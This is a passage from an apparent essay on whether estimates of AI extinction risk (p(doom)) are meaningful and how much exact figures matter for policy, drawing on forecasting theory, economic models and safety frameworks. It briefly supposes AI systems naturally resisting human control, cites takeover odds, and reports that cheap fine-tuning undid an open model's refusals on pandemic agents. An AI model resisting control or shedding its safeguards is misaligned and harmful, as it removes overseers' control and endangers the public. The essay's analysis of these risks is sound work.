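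Narayanan and Kapoor think track records couldn't help even in principle, because of how scoring treats rare events. They compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same except that she never goes below 1%. They calculate that being 95% sure that the first would score better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overstating rare risks is undetectable.

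This conclusion is too strong. The figure of a trillion assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck far outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel, and a similar calculation for the Brier score gives about 80,000 questions. Only about 800 of these would have a true probability below 1%, and the rest contribute nothing to the comparison. A larger exaggeration would be even easier to detect. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, we would have good reason to think her figures were too high, since sound 1% forecasts would produce that result only 5% of the time. But these tests all use other rare events, and someone who judges floods and bank failures well might still judge superintelligence badly.

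Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. They argue, less convincingly, that scoring rules encourage an unsure forecaster to choose the higher end of her range, but as a footnote explains, the rules reward her for reporting the average of the range. The average may well be above her median, but it is also the right figure to bet on, as it was with Froolow's distributions.

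They leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk because, they argue, people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for politics, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high.

### What betting arguments prove

The classic defence of subjective probability doesn't need past cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple version. Suppose someone's degree of belief that a claim is true is 0.51, and that it is false, also 0.51. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.02, and since exactly one will pay out, she loses two cents whatever happens. To avoid sure losses like this, her degrees of belief have to follow the rules of probability, whether the claim is about a coin toss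 or the end of the world.

But the Dutch book argument only requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other. A bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from someone who gives doom a 10% chance and its absence 90%, from someone who gives them 0.001% and 99.999%, or from someone who declines to bet.

Even without a precedent, checking figures against one another can expose mistakes. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* describes someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the total, ten times her starting figure. If she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying" instead,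 the inconsistency would not have been visible.

Alexander has a better argument for treating such numbers as informative. In his example, the forecasting group Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Events to which the group gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, and other good forecasters would arrive at a similar number. The group revises the number sensibly as news comes in, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks a number that meets all these conditions deserves to be called the chance of the event, though he would accept another word for it if anyone had a metaphysical objection.

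A p(doom) has few of these properties. Nobody can check its calibration, good forecasters don't converge, and no trader will make enough decisions about human extinction for the benefits to show. People can update their estimates sensibly as news arrives, if they say in advance what would change them. Alexander gives his own figure, 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100, and agrees that people should treat probabilities about AI as more tentative than those about politics. His defence shows that he is entitled to express that belief as a percentage, but the 20% lacks the kind of track record that made the 17% informative to the oil trader.

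### Words and percentages

Describing probabilities in words also has drawbacks. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to common phrases, and they interpreted the same phrases very differently. Alexander notes that landing people on Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then are both "very unlikely", though only the second would need new laws of physics. If a space agency would act differently on a 5% chance and a 25% chance, its experts need some way to tell it which they mean. They could use a large enough set of carefully ranked phrases, but that would amount to a clumsy percentage scale.

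People also misread percentages, and they can disagree about whether the same figure is reassuring. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

A percentage from an expert also suggests that the expert calculated it. Valentine (2026) points out in *Probability, in public communication, is not just “a report of subjective uncertainty”* that most percentages people meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established procedure. If a financial adviser told a client that her savings had a 0.05% chance of being wiped out and later admitted to guessing, the client would be angry even if the guess was sincere. Valentine suggests that researchers first say that no good models exist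 and that their colleagues disagree about the basic assumptions, then give the number they would choose if forced. He admits that people who quote the number rarely include this preface. Saying "a small but serious chance" instead is easier to quote, but it leaves out the estimate.

### The number behind a refusal

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they could know that restrictions would do so if nobody can estimate the risk. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* asks how much restrictions would increase it. The objection is fair, because a claim that a policy raises the chance of extinction is a forecast about something that has never happened, and it needs at least as much support as the forecasts Narayanan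 and Kapoor criticise.

Defenders of p(doom) often add that anyone who refuses to give a number is still acting on one. Suppose a $1 billion safety measure would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. A government that rejects it because no estimate is reliable enough is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%. So refusing to estimate is not neutral, but the decision implies only an upper limit, which is as consistent with a risk of one in a billion as with 0.05%. In practice, a government may also reject a measure because it doubts that the measure would work.

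In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani denies that good decisions need a probability. He argues that people should propose possible actions, invite criticism of each, and repeat this roughly in proportion to how much the decision matters. They then choose the action that best survives the criticism. Committees often do something like this, and it works well when the criticism is that a plan is illegal or would backfire. It works less well when a critic says that a plan costs too much for so small a danger, because someone then has to estimate roughly how small the danger is.

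The principle about public reasons also applies more widely than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. If a company exposes the public to a danger, the public can reasonably ask why it believes the danger is acceptable. A government that forbids the company to continue owes it reasons, but the company also owes the public reasons, and "nobody can estimate the risk" seems a poor one.

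### Two people who both say 10%

Alexander gives three examples of events with a 50% chance: a fair coin lands heads, a coin biased in an unknown direction lands heads, and an unknown process produces whichever of two results somebody has arbitrarily labelled "heads". He argues that the number is meant to describe the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows. Listeners who care about that can ask, and they should, because how much is known affects how far new evidence should move the estimate. Ten heads in a row would hardly change a sensible person's estimate for the fair coin, but would change it a great deal for the biased one.

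The same is true of p(doom). Ines and Tom, two invented forecasters, both put it at 10%. Both also think there is a 20% chance that advanced AI systems will naturally resist human control. Ines's estimate depends almost entirely on this possibility. Tom is mainly worried about what people will do with AI, so it makes little difference to his. Researchers then run a large trial that has a 90% chance of finding resistance if the tendency is real, and a 10% chance of a false alarm if it isn't.

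| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if AI systems naturally resist control | 46% | 12% |
| Risk if they don't | 1% | 9.5% |
| Estimate today | 10% | 10% |
| Estimate if the trial finds resistance | 32% | 11% |
| Estimate if the trial finds none | 2% | 10% |

Today Ines and Tom should accept the same bets on the final outcome. But Ines has good reason to pay for the trial and keep her plans flexible until the results are in, while Tom would learn very little from it. If a journalist published their estimates side by side, readers would see two identical figures and miss this difference.

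Tom's estimate is firm with respect to this trial, but he doesn't necessarily have better evidence. His firmness may come from years of studying misuse or from stubbornness. The economist John Maynard Keynes used the term "weight" for the quantity of relevant evidence in an argument's premises, as Peden explains in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes’s “Weight of Arguments”*. Extra evidence can increase the weight without changing the probability.

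Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser that distinguishes a probability from three kinds of confidence in it. They think AI estimates do badly on two of these, a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion. The third is how far the estimate might move as new information arrives. A forecaster can report this without knowing the true risk, by saying which results would change her estimate and by how much. Her honesty can also be checked, because her present figure has to equal the average of the figures she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she says 10% today but fully expects to say 20% next year, she should say 20% now.

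### Ranges and deep uncertainty

The obvious way to show doubt is to give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator who is unsure of a 40% error rate could say that it lies between 25% and 50%. Imprecise probability formalizes this by replacing the single number with a lower and an upper one. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of related methods, argues that one ordinary probability cannot express both the randomness of an event and our ignorance of the process behind it. As early as 1854, the logician George Boole, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, thought it "unphilosophical" to claim that the strength of an expectation could be measured numerically.

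A range has an advantage over a single figure when someone knows almost nothing. Alexander says that a person with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%, but that answer depends on how she divides up the possible outcomes. If she lists extinction, permanent loss of power and neither, the same reasoning gives each a third, so extinction falls from 50% to 33% without any new information. A very wide range avoids this problem but gives very little information.

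In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Elga (2010) uses a pair of bets to argue that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities. In a version with invented figures, someone's probability for an event is the whole range from 20% to 80%. The first bet wins her $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses her $10 if it does. At 20% she expects to gain $10, but at 80% she expects to lose $5, so her range gives her no clear reason to accept. The second bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, which leaves her equally undecided. She could reasonably turn down each bet, even though the two together would pay her $5 whatever happens.

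She might reply that she would take both bets if she saw them as a package. Elga challenges her to explain why her answer to the second should depend on whether she has already accepted the first. This is a serious problem for a theory of perfect rationality. It matters less for a public body, because occasionally missing a guaranteed $5 may be better than pretending to know more than it does. The more practical difficulty is choosing the ends of the range, since a forecaster who can't justify 10% will probably find it just as hard to justify 3% and 30%.

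Another approach does without probabilities. When analysts can't agree on a model or on the probabilities to put into it, which they call deep uncertainty, they can compare how each plan would turn out in many different futures and look for plans that do tolerably well in most of them. A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* recommends this over explicit probabilities, and argues that a decision-maker who can halve the odds of something doesn't need to be told that they would fall from 27.45% to 13.725%. That is right for choosing between precautions against the same danger, but it doesn't help much with dividing a budget between AI and pandemics. The analyst also has to decide which futures to include, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

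### Scenarios and reasons

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered what kind of machine would supply it. Their figure could have been perfectly accurate even if they did not foresee laptops and games consoles. A p(doom) could fail in the same way, by being roughly right about the size of the danger without identifying its source.

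*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends building scenarios that trace how a hazard causes harm. Nielsen works through one in which a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a virus as infectious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A sceptic says that developers will train the system to refuse. Nielsen answers that such training is easy to undo, and cites an experiment in which a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. The sceptic then points to the police, intelligence agencies and controls on virus-making equipment. The dispute is then over whether those institutions could adapt fast enough, a much better question than whether the risk is 5% or 15%. The scenario also reaches people who dismiss the subject because they find a rebellious AI implausible, since here the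 AI does what its user asks.

Writing out the reasons adds information that speakers usually leave out. Koçak and colleagues studied podcast interviews and found that 76% of conclusions rested on an argument with at least one unstated premise. About a third of claims about causes were implicit, and these claims were the most common source of disagreements about existential risk.

A scenario can also mislead, because each added detail makes it easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as described. Readers still need some indication of how plausible the scenario is and how much of the danger it covers, and giving one requires a rough probability.

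### When informed people disagree

Some people take the spread of estimates as evidence against all of them. Véliz thinks predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

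Disagreement about the risk from AI should make everyone less confident in their own figure, including people who are sure that the risk is tiny. If two thermometers in the same room read 2 and 20 degrees, at least one is faulty, and it makes sense to trust both less, but not to conclude that the room is at zero. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than more pessimistic forecasters, so she must see some reason to prefer their answer.

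Averaging can't remove biases that forecasters share, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it helps here. When opinions are far apart, the result also depends heavily on the method of averaging. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* debate an alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the two odds together and takes the square root. For the same pair it gives 1.6%. Each method has respectable arguments for it, so an analyst could report either figure in good faith.

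One reader of Hanania's article suspects that some optimists are counting on governments to ban or severely limit the technology. If so, any average will also mix answers to different questions.

The philosopher Lee Elkin argues that a set of probabilities can help when equally well-informed people disagree. If one person estimates 0.1% and another 20%, this approach keeps both figures instead of merging them into one that neither person believes. If an outsider has to bet and has no idea whose assumptions are better, the ordinary average is the right figure to use. But it is about as unstable as an estimate can be, because one convincing argument about who is right could move it close to 0.1% or 20%. The outsider would have to look for that argument in the reasons behind the two estimates.

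## Does the exact figure matter for what should be done?

A government that can't tell whether the risk from AI is 0.1% or 20% still has to decide what to do about it. Some precautions make sense at either figure, but others make sense only if the risk is high enough. In one economic model, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from 40 years of rapid AI-driven growth to an immediate stop.

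### Eight million expected lives

The standard way to compare uncertain outcomes is by expected value: multiply how good or bad each outcome is by its probability, then add up the results. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives a short example. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman had just won a Fields Medal, given up mathematical research and set up an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. If they could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, Gowers writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. For a round eight billion people, the sum is

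0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000.

This calculation doesn't depend on p(doom) if "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point, since a fall from 50% to 49.9% saves as many expected lives as a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. If it instead means a thousandth of the existing risk, the mathematicians save 800,000 expected lives when the risk is 10% and 80,000 when it is 1%. People often think of their contribution in this second way, as solving a small part of a problem, and they then need a p(doom) to estimate its value. In both versions, the least certain input is the effect of the mathematicians' work, which nobody has measured.

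Gowers does not try to persuade readers of any particular estimate, because he is too uncertain. He used to worry more about climate change, and avoided studying AI risk partly because he feared what he would have to do if he came to believe, say, in a 30% chance of extinction within five years. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now sorts the arguments into first reactions, the usual replies to them, and the replies to those, and has concluded that his own objections were mostly first reactions with well-known answers. He joined the institute's advisory panel because he doesn't know how worried to be and the stakes are high. That is a good reason for some mathematicians to study the question, which costs little, but not enough to justify an expensive treaty.

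### A low bar for investigation

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the general rule that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted the rule to have a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", because he thought well-qualified people were forgetting it when they discussed AI. His main example is a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings of existential risk as fearmongering and urged people to discuss present harms.

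Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Six months earlier, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that the rockets' rubber seals could fail catastrophically. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against launching. Their managers at first agreed, but NASA pressed them, and one official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled the engineers.

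NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th launch. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 launches was about 1 in 4,000 at the managers' rate and 22% at the engineers' rate. Nobody had to settle this disagreement to see that the launch should wait for warmer weather. A credible warning was enough, because a delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives.

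Price also argues that the two sides of such a dispute have different burdens of proof. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to set aside a warning about human extinction needs to be extremely sure, and should ask how likely they are to be wrong. This is convincing as a rule about what to investigate, but it doesn't show that action with serious drawbacks needs equally little evidence. Price's own recommendation is modest, that the people who study AI's present harms and those who study its long-term dangers should work together.

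A well-known objection to relying on expected value, called "Pascal's mugging", is that it can justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and promises to save a billion lives by magic if you hand it over. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. If you hesitate, he can promise to save a billion times as many lives. As long as your probability doesn't fall as fast as his promises grow, he can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

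Price accepts that this worry is reasonable in general, and says any practical answer has to consider the expertise of the people giving the warning. He thinks the worry is irrelevant to AI for now, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. But a mugger can also claim a 10% chance, so this answer depends mostly on whether the people making the claim are credible. Price points to leading computer scientists such as Stuart Russell. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reply that expertise in computer science doesn't make someone's estimate of extinction reliable.

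Small probabilities can also arise when one person decides what to do. If 10,000 researchers together cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, each contributes an average reduction of one in ten million, or 800 expected lives saved. Any one of them will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. Their choice is more like voting than Pascal's mugging, because they can first ask whether the whole programme would plausibly work, whereas the mugger's promise is not part of a larger programme.

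Many people conclude that the exact figure hardly matters. In the comments under Hanania's article, one reader argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because in either case people should try to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a p(doom) of only a few percent, calls 30% reasonable too, and says that people should do more whatever the exact numbers are. A commenter there puts the risk of human extinction over ten years at about one in ten million, partly because mammal species typically last a million years, though that record is little guide to a danger no mammal has faced before. At one in ten million, eliminating the risk would save 800 expected lives. The difference between 2% and 17% may therefore not matter much to a government, but a difference as large as that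 between 2% and 0.00001% certainly does.

### When precautions cost something

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a pause in AI development that delayed it by a year would mean six million more deaths. To save as many lives, the pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points (6 million out of 8 billion people). That is less than a hundredth of the total risk for someone whose p(doom) is 10%, but three-quarters of it for someone whose p(doom) is 0.1%, which would be a large reduction for a one-year pause to achieve.

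Precautions can also create dangers. A treaty that puts all advanced AI under one agency might prevent a reckless race but make a permanent dictatorship easier to set up. If the treaty removes a tenth of the risk from AI and adds half a percentage point of risk from dictatorship, it reduces the total risk only when the original risk from AI is above 5%.

Other causes compete for the same money. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would remove 1% of the extinction risk, and a vaccination programme can save a life for $5,000.

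| Risk of extinction from AI | Expected lives saved by the research | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $125,000 |

If only people alive today are counted, the research is a better use of the money if the risk is 10% and a worse one if it is 1%. Attention is limited too. Harford argues that the most dangerous risks are the ones people have stopped watching, and worries that AI companies have captured so much attention that people are forgetting nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises.

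Some precautions don't depend on the exact figure because they are useful anyway. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* expresses doubt that AI systems will act on their own motives, but acknowledges that criminals and governments could use them to do terrible damage. It predicts that the necessary measures will be more readily available and less sweeping than people who predict catastrophe suppose. For example, a company can justify spending on computer security by the cost of ordinary hacking, without estimating p(doom).

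### Growth against risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Based on the values American policymakers put on preventing deaths, a year of an average American's life is worth about six times what that person consumes in a year.

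If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should go ahead. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and they should stop. The decision changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%.

People in the model who go ahead with AI eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable as they get richer. At a 1% yearly risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how much they gain from extra wealth.

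| How extra wealth affects wellbeing | Best choice at a yearly risk of 1% | Growth in consumption | Total risk accepted | Best choice at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling adds the same amount | Use AI for 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | Stop at once |
| The gains approach a ceiling | Use AI for 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | Stop at once |
| The gains approach a ceiling faster | Use AI for 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | Stop at once |

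In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) calls this choice "The Oppenheimer Question". He describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up" and stresses that the answer is extremely sensitive to them. It is just as sensitive to the value of wealth, which no research on AI can settle. If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Poorer people have more to gain from extra income, so they could reasonably accept a risk that richer people would refuse, although both would face the same extinction.

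There is an important exception if AI also helps people live much longer. Jones finds that they may then reasonably accept large risks, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. But Jones also notes that AI is most likely to be dangerous in the same futures in which it is most useful. Suppose the overall risk is 10%, and there is a 50% chance that AI ever becomes powerful enough either to cure most diseases or to kill everyone. People should then weigh the cures against a risk of 20%, because less powerful AI would bring neither the cures nor the danger.

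### How much to spend

A second model assumes that people will build advanced AI and estimates how much they should pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values preventing one death at $10 million, the figure American agencies typically use. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per head. Jones also points to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3% and led the United States to give up nearly 4% of its output.

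The main version of the model rests on these assumptions:

- AI poses a single 1% risk of extinction, ten years from now, if nobody spends anything to reduce it.
- Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's economic output would eliminate half of the part that can be eliminated.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Only the starting risk changes in the next table. Jones gives the three middle results, and the first and last follow from his equation.

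| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | about 40% |

The exact figure matters most among the lowest risk estimates in the table. Below a starting risk of about 0.24%, the model's recommended spending is zero. Above that, spending rises much more slowly than risk, so a tenfold increase in risk from 1% to 10% raises the budget by a factor of only about two and a half.

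Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including a starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) notes that 1% of American output is more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Jones as saying the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

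The weakest assumption is about what money can achieve. There are no data on how much safety a year's economic output would buy, and if spending were a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the best amount to spend would again be zero. A government could also be unable to spend hundreds of billions usefully, because few people know how to do the research. The model is therefore much better for showing that removing a 1% risk would be worth a lot than for setting a budget. A smaller programme that measured how well different kinds of safety work succeed would help with setting one.

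Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what an imaginary planner acting for all humanity would do. They also find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety. If people can't reduce the risk to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI, AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. This result reverses only if wellbeing can grow without limit as people get richer, as it does in the first row of Jones's growth table. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

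### What the future adds to the sum

Jones and Gowers count only people alive today. Other writers also count everyone who might live later, perhaps trillions of people, which makes the expected value of reducing extinction risk enormous. The philosopher David Thorstad, the reviewer who gave Carlsmith's scenario a probability of 0.00002%, argues that these calculations often leave out the risks humanity will face after the present danger has passed.

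In a simple version of his argument, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r.

If the risk r is 20% in every century, humanity can expect the equivalent of four more centuries. Halving the risk for this century alone raises that to four and a half. If r is 2%, the same change raises the expected future from 49 centuries to 49 and a half. The gain is half a century in both cases because a higher p(doom) makes this century's risk larger but also shortens the future humanity can expect if it survives. In general, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever the risk is.

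The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% in every later one, perhaps because people learn to control AI, halving this century's risk adds 100 centuries to humanity's expected future. If this century's risk is 2% instead, halving it adds 10. Anyone who claims astronomical benefits from AI safety therefore needs to estimate both p(doom) and the risk in later centuries, and the second estimate is even harder to support. Thorstad also objects that such calculations tend to assume a very large future population, though people may choose to have few children.

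His criticism is strong against arguments that depend on trillions of future people. It is much weaker against Jones's case for spending, because Jones gives future generations no weight. It doesn't affect Gowers's figure of eight million, as long as readers remember that these people would otherwise die early and will all eventually die of something else.

### Forecasts that assume someone will act

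A low forecast may be low because the forecaster expects governments to prevent the disaster. Suppose she puts the risk at 5% if they regulate AI strictly and 50% if they don't, and thinks there is a 90% chance that they will. Her overall estimate is

(0.9 × 5%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 9.5%.

If a minister reads "9.5%", decides that the danger is too small to justify regulation and drops the bill, the risk rises to 50%. Regulating would have lowered the risk by 45 percentage points, nearly five times the published figure, but the minister could not have worked that out from the figure alone. Another commenter under Hanania's article makes this point, arguing that the fact that forecasters aren't very worried is not a valid reason to leave AI unregulated, since they may be expecting regulation.

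The same problem affects high estimates, which support a new law only if the forecaster thinks the law would work. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is unusually clear about what his estimate assumes. He thinks the odds of an AI takeover are roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

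The starting risk in Jones's spending model is the risk if nobody spends anything to reduce it. The 2023 survey did not ask AI researchers to assume this, so some of them probably factored in efforts to reduce the risk. Using the survey's 5% as the model's starting risk may therefore understate that risk and make the recommended budget too low.

### Setting a limit

Other dangerous industries often have a maximum acceptable risk. Stuart Russell has compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, where companies must show that a design is safe enough before using it, and argues that the limit for human extinction should be much stricter than the one for a reactor meltdown. Price makes a similar comparison with commercial flights. About 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year give a risk of roughly one in ten million per flight, which he offers as a very crude upper bound on the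 acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species.

If Price's limit applied to each year of AI development, Hubinger's 10% over ten years, or about 1% a year, would be about 100,000 times the limit. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 100 times the limit. So a strict limit also makes precision less important, at least for anyone whose estimate is not extremely low. But a year of AI development may not be the right equivalent of a flight. If the limit applied to each new model instead, and companies released 1,000 models that all just met it, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000. Adrian Kent's criterion for particle colliders would allow far less risk than either version of this limit.

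No existing method can show that an AI system's risk is below one in ten million, so a limit at that level would in practice be a ban. Supporters may welcome that, but they should argue for a ban and address its drawbacks instead of presenting the limit as a test that a careful company could pass.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a compromise in which companies state how much risk is acceptable, but use that level mainly to decide which AI capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards. Companies would then base their decisions on tests for those capabilities, because risk estimates are still too unreliable. They think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level, and that it could guide decisions more directly if the estimates improve.

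Laws and company policies have mostly avoided setting a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and requires its developer to assess and reduce them. A Californian law passed in 2025 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing such risks, but sets no limit on the probability of such an incident.

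The safety framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 bases its thresholds on what a model can do. One threshold is whether a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. If so, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it. Testers can investigate this now, whereas they can't measure a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction. But someone still has to decide how much help is too much and which safeguards are enough. Those decisions depend on how likely an attack is and how many people it might kill, even if the framework never states a figure for either.
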